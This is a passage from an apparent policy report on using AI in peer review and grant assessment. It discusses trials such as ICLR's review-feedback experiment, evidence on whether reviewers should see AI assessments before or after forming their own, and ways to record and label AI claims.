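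Having AI flag possible problems makes the process faster and more consistent, but it also lets the AI choose where people look. A busy editor may investigate every flag and read little else. Frontiers reminds reviewers that a manuscript can pass all the automated checks and still have scientific faults.

People are much freer to decide for themselves when an AI points out a fault they can check than when it gives a verdict. Suppose an AI reviewing a clinical trial points out that the methods section gives 221 patients and the results table 212. The editor can compare the two passages in a minute. If the AI has misread the table, the editor can drop the point. If the discrepancy is real, the editor understands the problem and can ask the authors about it. But if the AI says only that the trial's evidence is weak, the editor would have to evaluate the whole trial to check that claim. An editor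 without the time can only trust the verdict or ignore it.

A policy can therefore require an AI report to quote the relevant passage for each fault it lists. For an alleged omission, the report can instead state what is missing and where a reader would expect to find it.

### Comments on a reviewer's draft

An AI can also comment on a review instead of on the paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in a large randomised trial at ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none, half or all of each paper's reviews for feedback, depending on the group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system compared it with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then posted comments that only the reviewer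 and the program chairs could see, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

In this system, two calls to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted comments separately, a third merged them, a fourth checked them against the paper and removed trivial ones, and a fifth formatted them. Automated tests then blocked comments that only praised the reviewer or repeated the review. The system never received the reviewer's scores, and its designers didn't intend it to suggest new ideas.

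Thakkar and colleagues selected 22,467 reviews for feedback. The system found nothing worth improving in 2,692 of them, and its comments on another 829 failed the tests, so 18,946 reviews received feedback. Reviewers later revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the feedback's effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that needed no comments. But even if none of the selected reviews without feedback were revised, 5,031 of the 22,467 were, or 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points above the control group's rate.

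Zou and Thakkar made too broad a claim when they reported, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on ICLR's blog, that AI feedback improved reviews in 89% of cases. The figure comes from 100 pairs of original and revised reviews, which two AI researchers compared without knowing which was which. Thakkar and colleagues chose the pairs from reviewers who had received three or four comments and adopted more than 60% of them. The figure therefore excludes everyone who ignored the feedback, and people who revise a review usually improve it anyway. A comparison with the 2,103 revised reviews in the control group would have shown how much of the improvement came from the AI.

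The effects on scores were small. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and average score changes didn't differ significantly. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference wasn't statistically significant either. If the groups contained two-thirds and one-third of the 11,553 papers, respectively, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so the feedback could have raised acceptance a little.

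Two examples in the trial's paper show how AI comments can affect the substance of a review. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer replaced the question, which the paper had already answered, with a request for Llama 3 results on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI offered two sample questions about other tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. Asking an LLM for questions to put to the authors would have broken the rules of ICML's permissive track, though the ICLR reviewer had at least raised the objection before the AI expanded on it.

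In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received these comments and interviewed nine. More than half (56.9%) said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so those who volunteered for the survey were probably unusually engaged. Those who revised mostly added explanations or clarified their wording, and one said they had changed some language but not their decisions. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

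Many interviewees found the comments too general. One had already explained why the authors should add an experiment, and the AI told him to ask them why they hadn't done it. Several wanted AI to summarise papers or search the literature instead. That would help with harder parts of the job, but it would also give the AI more influence over their opinion.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the feedback weakened reviewers' sense of ownership or accountability. When asked whether it had, reviewers gave average answers close to neutral, 3.9 and 3.6 on a seven-point scale. These averages are mildly reassuring, but some reviewers may still have felt less responsible. Chen and colleagues also suggest that repeated prompts to elaborate could change what reviewers think a good review is. In this way the AI can influence how much explanation reviewers are expected to give authors, even if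 it never evaluates a paper.

Overall, comments on a draft review seem worthwhile. The reviewer has already formed an opinion, and pointing to a table the reviewer overlooked can stop a mistaken objection before it reaches the area chair. But the trial's system rarely did this, because its designers required it to quote the paper directly before correcting a misunderstanding. That was a sensible precaution with a 2024 model, and a newer model might make more corrections under the same requirement.

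### A full critique

An AI that writes a full critique also chooses which objections to raise. Such a critique can be very useful, because current models find many errors that reviewers miss. But even if every objection is correct and tied to a passage, the AI's selection can steer the decision.

A grant application might have an excellent idea, a strong team, a slightly optimistic timetable, a small sample and a vague data plan. An AI that looks only for faults will list the last three. A panel member can confirm all three and still underrate the application, because the report does not prompt them to consider the idea or the team. Asking the AI for strengths as well would help, but it would still choose which ones to mention.

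The faults that an AI review omits also matter. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, reviews by GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns a model had classified as essential, 34% of those it classified as recommended, and 12% of the minor ones. Coverage was highest for essential concerns, which is encouraging, but the reviews still missed more than half of them. No single human reviewer would raise every concern in the pool either, but automation bias can make an AI's list seem complete.

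Besides leaving out scores, AAAI tried to limit its AI reviews to factual matters. Its *Overview of the AI Review System* reserves subjective judgments for people. But a critique can't be entirely factual, because deciding that a missing baseline deserves a paragraph and an awkward figure only a sentence involves a view of what matters in the paper.

### Scores and recommendations

A score adds a judgment about how the strengths and weaknesses balance. Scores let an organiser rank thousands of cases in a day. But the decider cannot check a number by itself, and two AI reports that list the same faults could justify quite different scores.

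*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found that, on 50 papers from ICLR 2026, people gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. A conference that only needed a ranking could correct for a model that scored every paper higher than people did by the same amount. That might help with GPT-5, whose scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score for each paper. It wouldn't help with Llama 4, which gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected papers 8.03.

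The 0.62 is much higher than the 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues found for AI scores in their own experiment. The studies used different models, prompts and papers, so an organiser can't assume either figure applies elsewhere.

A recommendation goes further because it includes a view of where the threshold should be. A funder has to consider its budget and priorities as well as the quality of an application, and reasonable people can disagree about those. A recommendation also gives a tired decision-maker something to approve. For both reasons, an institution should permit recommendations last, if at all.

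### Permissions for a grant panel

Many grant panels can't use any of these permissions yet. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI through its notice *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023). AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023) reported the agency's concern that nobody could guarantee where the data would go or who would use it. Columbia University's *NIH Peer Review Process* explains that the ban on uploads covers critiques as well as applications, so reviewers can't paste in their own critiques to correct the grammar. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban but allowed applicants to use AI in limited ways.

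Other funders restricted generative AI at about the same time. According to Library Learning Space, the Australian Research Council banned it in July 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) was still studying the issue then, and in December 2023 it barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, told assessors in 2024 not to use generative AI in their assessments. Funders revise these rules, so a panel should first check its funder's current notice.

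A funder that wants to allow more AI contributions should consider where each would enter the process. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the agency's process. At least three reviewers critique each application and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9. The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half. All its members then give final scores, and NIH staff weigh the results against the agency's priorities before proposing awards.

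An AI score would do the most harm at the preliminary stage. If it counted equally with three human scores, a four-point error would move the average by a whole point, and the application could miss the discussion where someone might have noticed the error. Having the AI point out a contradiction in the budget at this stage would be much less risky, because a reviewer could check the budget.

The table suggests rules for a funder that has approved a secure tool and still wants its panel to judge merit.

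| AI contribution | What the panel gains | Judgment that passes to the AI | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language editing | Clearer critiques | How strongly to put a point | Allow, if the reviewer compares the result with their own text |
| Help with understanding | Faster grasp of unfamiliar methods | What the application means | Allow explanations, but not a summary in place of reading |
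| Checks of verifiable facts | Fewer missed contradictions and omissions | Where people look first | Allow, if a person confirms each fault |
| Comments on a draft critique | Fewer vague or mistaken objections | How much explanation is enough | Allow, but without new objections |
| Full critique | More faults found | Which strengths and weaknesses to raise | Allow only in a trial, with each fault tied to a passage |
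| Score | Quick ranking | How strengths and weaknesses balance | Don't allow |
| Recommendation | A quicker decision | Whether the application deserves the money | Don't allow |

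## Deciding when people see the AI's assessment

A panel that has settled what AI may contribute still has to choose when its members see it. A list of faults may anchor a reviewer who hasn't opened the application much more than one who has already written a critique. An organiser can choose between three orders:

- **AI first.** The person reads the AI report before the case. An arbitrator who opens the AI's draft award before the parties' submissions is working in this order.
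- **AI alongside.** The person gets the case and the AI report together, like a judge who finds a risk score in a defendant's file.
- **AI after.** The person reads the case and records a judgment, then sees the AI report and may change the judgment.

AI alongside easily turns into AI first, because a busy person with both documents will often start with the shorter one.

### Two plans for holding the report back

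The organisers of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, expect to show reviewers an AI report only after the reviewers have submitted their own. Journals commonly withhold other reviewers' reports until then too. The AI reports would come from a specialist service at about $30 each, since reviewers can already get an ordinary chatbot's opinion. The organisers accept that waiting could waste time if the AI report raises issues a reviewer would have wanted to address, but they think this is better than having reviewers anchor on one report, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

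The journal plans the opposite order for editors, who would get an AI assessment of each paper before deciding whether to send it to reviewers. The difference makes sense because this assessment would point to problems they can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If it proves accurate, the journal may later return flagged papers to their authors before an editor has looked at them. The authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any valid problems. Under that arrangement, the AI would be deciding, and the authors would have to act to reverse the result.

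Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, propose waiting longer, so that nobody sees an AI review until the reviewers have written their own reviews and held an initial discussion of the paper. The reviewers would then use the AI review to look for issues they had overlooked. Under the Alignment journal's plan, a reviewer who submits early could bring the AI's points into the discussion and so let the AI set the agenda. Waiting prevents this, but the reviewers may then have to reopen the discussion, and a group that has just agreed is probably harder to persuade than one person.

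Parra and colleagues also suggest that AI could draft the meta-review, which the reviewers would check and expand. That would return to showing people the AI's assessment first, at the stage closest to the decision. A conference that liked the rest of the proposal could ask the area chair to write down a recommendation and the main reasons for it before opening the draft.

### Three reviewers and one AI report

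Suppose three reviewers each judge whether a paper meets a conference's standard, and the majority decides. Each is wrong 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

P(wrong majority) = (3 × 0.3² × 0.7) + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If three reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority decision is wrong 21.6% of the time. But if all three follow one AI report that is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time.

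If just two reviewers follow the AI, the whole benefit is lost, because two votes are a majority. If only one does, the panel still has three independent opinions, one of them the AI's, and the error rate stays at 21.6%. Using different chatbots might help, though probably not by much, since Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resemble one another more than human reviews do.

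The example assumes that the AI is no better than the reviewers. If it were wrong only 10% of the time, three reviewers who followed it would also be wrong 10% of the time, and protecting their independence would make the results worse. The break-even point is an AI error rate of 21.6%, and current models may well do better than that on questions with checkable answers. The calculation doesn't apply to judgments of a paper's importance, which have no measurable error rate.

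### Experiments on order

Most of the trials come from medicine, where graders can mark answers right or wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) directly compared consulting AI first with consulting it after answering. Seventy American physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the AI from the start. The other 43 wrote down their answers, pasted them into the AI along with the case, read its response and then kept or revised their answers.

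The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-after group 82%. The 3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so it may be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Physicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI on its own scored nearly 90%.

So the AI-first order, which both journal plans try to avoid, did at least as well. We would expect this from the break-even point, because the AI was better than most of the physicians and being pulled towards its answers helped them. The averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. In the AI-after group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because its members recorded no answer before seeing the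 AI's.

Everett and colleagues also noticed the AI anchoring on physicians' diagnoses. The AI was told to analyse each case independently first, but in a sample of cases, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An organiser should therefore generate the AI report from the case alone.

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether experts follow AI too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggested categories falsely attributed to an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,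 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

By contrast, *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard gave AI help to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found no average improvement, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial of a language model, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with the model alongside the case and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the group without it. Both failings can occur in the same workplace, since radiologists who have just seen ten good suggestions may trust the eleventh too much, and a physician with a firm diagnosis may ignore a correct suggestion.

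Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Fifty-three participants recorded their own diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise them. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases before the suggestion and 57.5% after it. When a participant was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the participant corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right and couldn't have misled anyone, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds.

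A control group of 44 people without AI got 37.2%, noticeably better than the AI group's first answers. The AI group had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), which may explain the gap. But people may also put less effort into a first answer when they know they will get help. If so, making reviewers commit first achieves little unless the first version counts.

Outside medicine, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested members of the public in Germany on whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people were no more accurate overall when they had to request the AI's answer than when they always saw it. In another, with 86 people, participants accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions when they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs,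 compared with 2.1% when the advice appeared alongside the photographs. But in a further 1.9% of decisions when they decided first, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements.

People deciding alone were wrong about 10.6% of the pairs the AI got right and 25.6% of the pairs it got wrong, so those shared mistakes were not a coincidence. Hard cases evidently mislead both people and the AI. Real panels therefore gain less from independence than the three reviewers in the example, and agreement between a person and an AI is weaker confirmation than it seems.

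Before these trials, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people making nutritional choices relied less on wrong AI advice under a group of designs, one of which had them decide before seeing the advice. As Kokje and colleagues point out, Buçinca's team combined the results for the different designs, which makes it hard to credit the effect to any one of them.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for keeping judgments independent. It tested a method in which people never see the AI's advice. A person and an AI judged each case separately. If they agreed, that was the decision, and if they disagreed, a second person broke the tie. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

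The gain came from how people handled disagreement. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly contradicted them in about 13. People who saw the AI's advice accepted 34% of the correct contradictions, which fixed about seven answers, and 20% of the wrong ones, which introduced about three errors. Tiebreakers sided with the AI more often, fixing about 15 answers and introducing about seven errors. When the AI was wrong, tiebreaking did worse than advice by about 12 points, so it is better suited to a reliable AI.

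It is also a poor model for adjudication as it stands, because it gives the AI a vote. If a judge and an AI disagreed and a second judge happened to agree with the AI, the AI would have changed the outcome without anybody weighing its reasons. Berger and colleagues calculated their results from decisions people had made in earlier studies, so the tiebreakers didn't know there was a tie. An organiser could still use disagreement as a reason to bring in a second person, who examines the case afresh before the final decision-maker settles it.

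Some evidence favours showing people the AI's assessment while they form their own. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output together with their own assessment than in a sequential hand-off. But a hand-off may not let clinicians revise anything, so it isn't necessarily the same as showing them the AI's assessment after they have made their own.

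### Judges, physicians and reviewers at work

Anchoring looks weaker in the field than in some of the experiments. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research, nearly all of it American, on judges who receive statistical risk scores. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises two of the main studies. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges stayed lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a pretrial score made little overall difference to their decisions.

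The same may be true of language models. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some physicians had help from a pre-consultation chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians without it. Like the judges' averages, this result is evidence against a uniform shift, but the comparison could easily miss a few badly misled physicians.

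It is uncertain how much of this applies to expert reviewers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the evidence is concentrated in diagnostic interpretation and mostly measures short-term results on single tasks. A diagnosis is a few words long and usually has a right answer, whereas an AI review is a page or more of argument. The review's main effect may be to change which issues a reviewer thinks about, which none of these accuracy scores would measure. Reviewers also spend hours on a paper in their own field, so they may be as hard to influence as the Virginia judges, at least when they aren't rushed.

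The two large conference experiments don't show which order is better either, because neither compared them. ICLR sent its AI feedback only after reviewers had submitted, and AAAI gave every paper an AI review. Nobody has yet shown that peer review decisions are more accurate when reviewers see the AI's assessment after forming their own, so the case for that order rests on keeping the reviewers' views separate and having a record of what each person thought beforehand.

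### What waiting costs

The most obvious drawback of showing the AI's assessment later is the extra time. Everett and colleagues' AI-after group spent 688 seconds on each case and the AI-first group 631, which wasn't a significant difference. When they excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra 10% or 15% is bearable for a reviewer, but probably not for an agency with thousands of claims. The agency could ask officers for less before they open the AI report, such as one sentence on whether the claimant can work.

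A peer reviewer might waste effort in a different way, by writing two pages about a paper's experiments before learning from the AI report that its main proof fails. The Alignment journal's plan for editors suggests a way to avoid this. An organiser can run checks for verifiable faults early, have a person confirm the findings, and give the confirmed faults to every reviewer at the start, leaving the AI's full critique for later.

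People may also defend their first view. In Berger and colleagues' study, people accepted correct advice only 34% of the time, and about half of the correctable answers in the kidney trial stayed wrong. But Rajpurkar's radiologists undervalued the AI too, so committing first can't be the only cause. Hiding a reviewer's first version from the other reviewers until the reviewer has seen the AI report should help, because the reviewer could then change it without embarrassment. The area chair could see both versions, which would give reviewers a reason to take the first one seriously. An area chair who has read the paper is also well placed to settle a disagreement between a reviewer and the AI, because they have no review of their own to defend.

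The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may consult their own chatbot beforehand. The Alignment journal tentatively plans to allow this and to have reviewers tick a box disclosing AI use, which everyone in the discussion can see. Its timing rule would then control only the journal's own report. A reviewer could submit an "independent" opinion that came largely from a chatbot, then take the journal's report as confirmation, when both might have come from the same model. A tick box for AI use wouldn't reveal this, so reviewers should also have to say whether they used AI before or after forming a view, and which model they used. Some will answer untruthfully, but honest reviewers will at least learn from the question what order to work in.

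### Recording changes after the AI report appears

The people affected by a decision also seem to care whether the decision-maker assessed the case before seeing the AI's output. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 570 members of the German public to imagine medical consultations. Participants trusted a decision less when AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features of an image, but this difference disappeared if the physician had assessed the images independently first. The consultations were imagined, and the order didn't significantly affect whether participants would follow the advice. Still, an institution that tells people its staff decide before seeing the AI report should be able to prove it.

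A workable record needs five steps:

1. The system generates the AI report from the case alone and keeps it closed.
2. The reviewer records a provisional score or outcome, the two or three reasons that decide it, and any AI use so far.
3. The system saves this version with the time, then opens the AI report.
4. For each change, the reviewer notes which AI point prompted it and what they checked in the file.
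5. The reviewer also gives a reason for rejecting any AI point that would change the outcome if it were true.

The last step is meant to keep reviewers from choosing whichever option takes less writing. If only changes needed a written reason, reviewers could save effort by leaving their assessments as they were. Requiring a reason only for disagreement with the AI, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, would let them save effort by agreeing with it.

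The record for one paper might look like this, on ICML's scale from 1 to 6:

| Point | Before the AI report | AI report | What the reviewer checked | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the strongest method | Missing; main reason to reject | It is in the appendix | Opened the appendix and found it | Objection withdrawn |
| Proof of the main theorem | Sound | One step needs an unstated assumption | Reread the proof; a footnote states it | No change |
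| Score | 3 | None given | Reconsidered the remaining reasons | 4 |

An area chair can read this record in a minute and see that the higher score came from a table in the appendix, which anyone can open. If the score had changed but the fourth column were empty, the area chair would have good reason to ask the reviewer why.

Across many cases, the organiser can count how often people change their judgments, in which direction, and how often they checked anything first. If reviewers adopt nearly every AI point without checking, the report is no longer advisory. If they change nothing in several hundred cases, the organiser is paying for reports that make no difference. To measure the AI's full influence, the organiser also needs to compare these cases with ones that had no AI report. The organiser should keep the record out of reviewer evaluations and awards, because reviewers will be less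 candid if it is used to rate them.

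## Labelling AI material so its influence stays visible

A record of what a reviewer changed after seeing the AI report covers only that reviewer and that case. The AI's points also end up in panel discussions, summaries and decision letters, where they reach people who never opened the report. An institution can keep track of these points by labelling its AI material with what produced the text, its purpose, and what someone has checked.

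### What a useful label contains

The label should name the AI system and its version because detection rates differ so much between models. It should also include the instructions, because a model told to look for faults will list them, and a panel member who doesn't know this may take the list for an overall verdict. Readers also need to know what the model received, since a report that a comparison is missing means little if the model wasn't given the appendix. The label should then separate the claims that a named person has checked from those that nobody has, and state that the AI report does not count as a vote.

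A funder might attach this label to an AI report on a grant application (all the details are fictional):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | AI report on application 417, a trial of a school reading programme. It makes four claims. |
| System | Model R, version 4.2, run once on 5 October 2026 in the funder's own review tool |
| Instructions | Find factual problems in the design, budget and timetable, and quote the passage for each. Do not assess the importance of the idea, the team or whether to fund the work. |
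| Supplied | The research plan and budget, with web search. No CVs, letters of support or reviewers' critiques. |
| Checked | Claim 1 (the plan recruits 240 pupils but the budget covers 180): correct. Claim 2 (no plan for pupils who change school): wrong, see page 7, withdrawn. Dana Cole, grants officer, compared both claims with the application on 6 October. |
| Not checked | Claim 3 (240 pupils are too few to detect the expected gain of 0.3 standard deviations). Claim 4 (a 2024 trial tested a similar programme). Nobody has looked for problems that the AI missed. |
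| Standing | Advisory. The report has no score and no vote, and panel members may ignore it. |
| Original | Link to the full instructions and the unedited output, saved on 5 October |

If the report were labelled only "AI-generated", a panel member would learn that the text might contain mistakes, which is true of any critique. They couldn't tell that claim 1 is solid, that claim 2 is wrong or that claim 3 needs someone who knows statistics. They would have to check all four claims or take all four on trust. They might also wonder why the report contained no praise for the team, not knowing that the funder had told the model not to assess it.

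Most of the label takes almost no staff time, because the review tool can fill in the system, instructions, inputs and link automatically. But checking four claims for each of 60 applications, at ten minutes a claim, would take 40 hours. A funder without that much staff time could check only the claims that might change an outcome and list the rest as unchecked.

Existing practice covers parts of this. AAAI clearly marked its AI reviews, and its published overview explained that the system received only the anonymous paper, but a general overview can't show which claims in a particular review someone has checked. The sample statement for authors in ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is a closer model. It lists the tasks for which they used AI, the tasks for which they didn't, and how they checked the results. The list of tasks without AI is worth copying because readers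 would otherwise have to guess whether AI was used for tasks the statement doesn't mention.

### How the label gets lost

An AI claim can lose its label, as the chatbot's objection lost its source in the earlier conference example. Suppose a panel member pastes claim 3 into her critique, the chair's summary mentions concerns about the sample size, and the funder's letter tells the applicant that the trial was too small. People wrote every sentence of that letter, so a rule that only requires a tag on AI-generated text would not apply to it, even though nobody has done the sample-size calculation.

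An AI summary that merges similar points can easily omit that one of them first came from an AI. AAAI planned to give its senior reviewers an AI summary of each paper's discussion and reviews, one of which was written by AI. For *Beyond Detection* (2026), Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interviewed 14 area chairs and program chairs at AI and human-computer interaction conferences. One thought AI use became especially risky at senior levels, because an AI-drafted meta-review can undermine a decision that is supposed to reflect expert judgment.

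An institution can use three devices together to keep the label attached:

- **Claim-level marking.** Each AI claim has a number and a status, such as "AI claim 3, unchecked", which people copy along with it. This works for quotation but not for a hurried paraphrase, unless the summary form asks for the source of every reason.
- **Separate fields.** The review form has one box for the reviewer's own assessment and another for AI material. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has a similar rule in The Unjournal's *AI/LLM use in evaluations*. Evaluators may use AI for checks too extensive to do by hand, but these should go in a separate section, link or footnote, with at least a sample that the evaluator has checked by hand.
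- **Links to the original.** Anyone who doubts a summary can open the AI's unedited output. The institution should save its own copy, because a chatbot conversation can change or disappear.

With all three in place, claim 3 would pass through the process differently:

| Document | Label lost | Label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Panel member's critique | The sample is too small. | The sample looks too small (AI claim 3). I haven't done the calculation. |
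| Panel summary | Reviewers had concerns about the sample size. | One reviewer repeated AI claim 3. Somebody needs to check it before the decision. |
| Decision letter | The trial is too small. | The trial needs about 350 pupils to detect the gain it expects, and plans for 240. |

The letter in the last column became possible because somebody did the sum. For two equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, the standard formula gives

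N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 348

So the AI was right, and a panel member now has a reason they can defend. The internal record should keep the AI's number beside that person's name so that, if several members read claim 3, the chair doesn't count their views as independent.

### What reviewers have to disclose

A funder can label its own AI report accurately because it ran the tool. It doesn't know what reviewers asked a chatbot at home, so it depends on them to disclose how they used AI.

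For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM in their reviews, and area chairs to do the same for meta-reviews. Both were responsible for the content, including anything the LLM had invented. ICLR (2025) restated the rule in November, after complaints about poor AI-generated reviews, and warned that offenders could have their own papers rejected. The rule was too broad, because reviewers had to disclose LLM use whether they had fixed a few commas or generated the entire review, and the announcement didn't specify how much detail to give. Enforcement also depended little on disclosures, since ICLR later reported that it had relied largely on flagging reviews that seemed to be AI-generated.

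ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which succeeds this rule for 2027, is much more demanding. Reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their initial assessment, written without AI, and everything they typed into the LLM during the conversation. ICLR suggests they consider skipping the LLM and submitting their original text. Comparing the initial assessment with the final review could show that an objection appeared only after the reviewer used the LLM.

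Two details may limit the benefit. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between the first assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, so a reviewer who learns from an LLM that their main objection was wrong might hesitate to drop it. Under the policy, senior area chairs and program chairs may also use the first assessment, but the policy doesn't mention the area chair, who would benefit most from seeing it.

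Newer and smaller venues have tried ways of disclosing AI use other than the Alignment journal's planned checkbox. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, provides a field on the review form where reviewers can describe how and how much they used AI, and the programme committee can read their answers. The Unjournal asks evaluators to mark any AI-written passages and ideally to link to their AI chats, though it describes this policy as still evolving.

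| Policy | What the reviewer reports | What a reader can trace |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2026 | Any LLM use, with no set level of detail | At least that the reviewer used an LLM |
| Alignment journal, planned | A ticked box | That the reviewer used AI |
| QIP | The nature and extent of AI use | Which tasks AI did, if the reviewer is specific |
| The Unjournal | Marked passages and, ideally, links to chats | Where a particular passage came from |
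| ICLR, 2027 | The reviewer's first assessment and LLM inputs | What changed after the reviewer used the LLM |

More detailed disclosure isn't always better. The Unjournal expects its evaluators to put in at least eight hours of human work, so asking for a link to their AI chats adds little to that. But at a conference with 76,000 reviews, hardly anybody would open the chats. Publishers mostly ask for less. Elsevier, in *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, asks for a short statement and exempts basic spelling and grammar checks. The ICMJE, which sets common standards for medical journals, asks reviewers in *Use of AI by Reviewers* to disclose AI use to the journal.

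Ye recommends distinguishing the roles AI played, so that help with understanding or language doesn't fall into the same category as generating critiques, calibrating scores or recommending an outcome. A large conference could do this by adding one question to each main objection, asking whether the reviewer thought of it or an AI raised it and, if an AI did, what the reviewer checked. The question takes a few seconds to answer and shows the area chair where an objection that might lead to rejection came from, which a general checkbox can't do.

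### Whether a label reduces the AI's influence

Labels on AI material would be more useful if they also led people to discount it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether they do in a study of 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but a random third of participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, a third were told that it was a human policy expert, and a third were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

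The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Support rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result wasn't due to people missing or doubting the label.

The comparison with the human label is more relevant to adjudication, because an unlabelled AI objection usually appears under a reviewer's name. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced the effect by 1.04 points, with an interval from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. The interval therefore includes a loss of up to about 30% of the message's influence (2.89 / 9.74 ≈ 0.30), though the best estimate is about a tenth. Gallegos and colleagues also note that they chose topics on which few people had firm views, and that the study reflects how Americans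 saw AI in 2024. Calling the model an "expert" may also have given it some authority.

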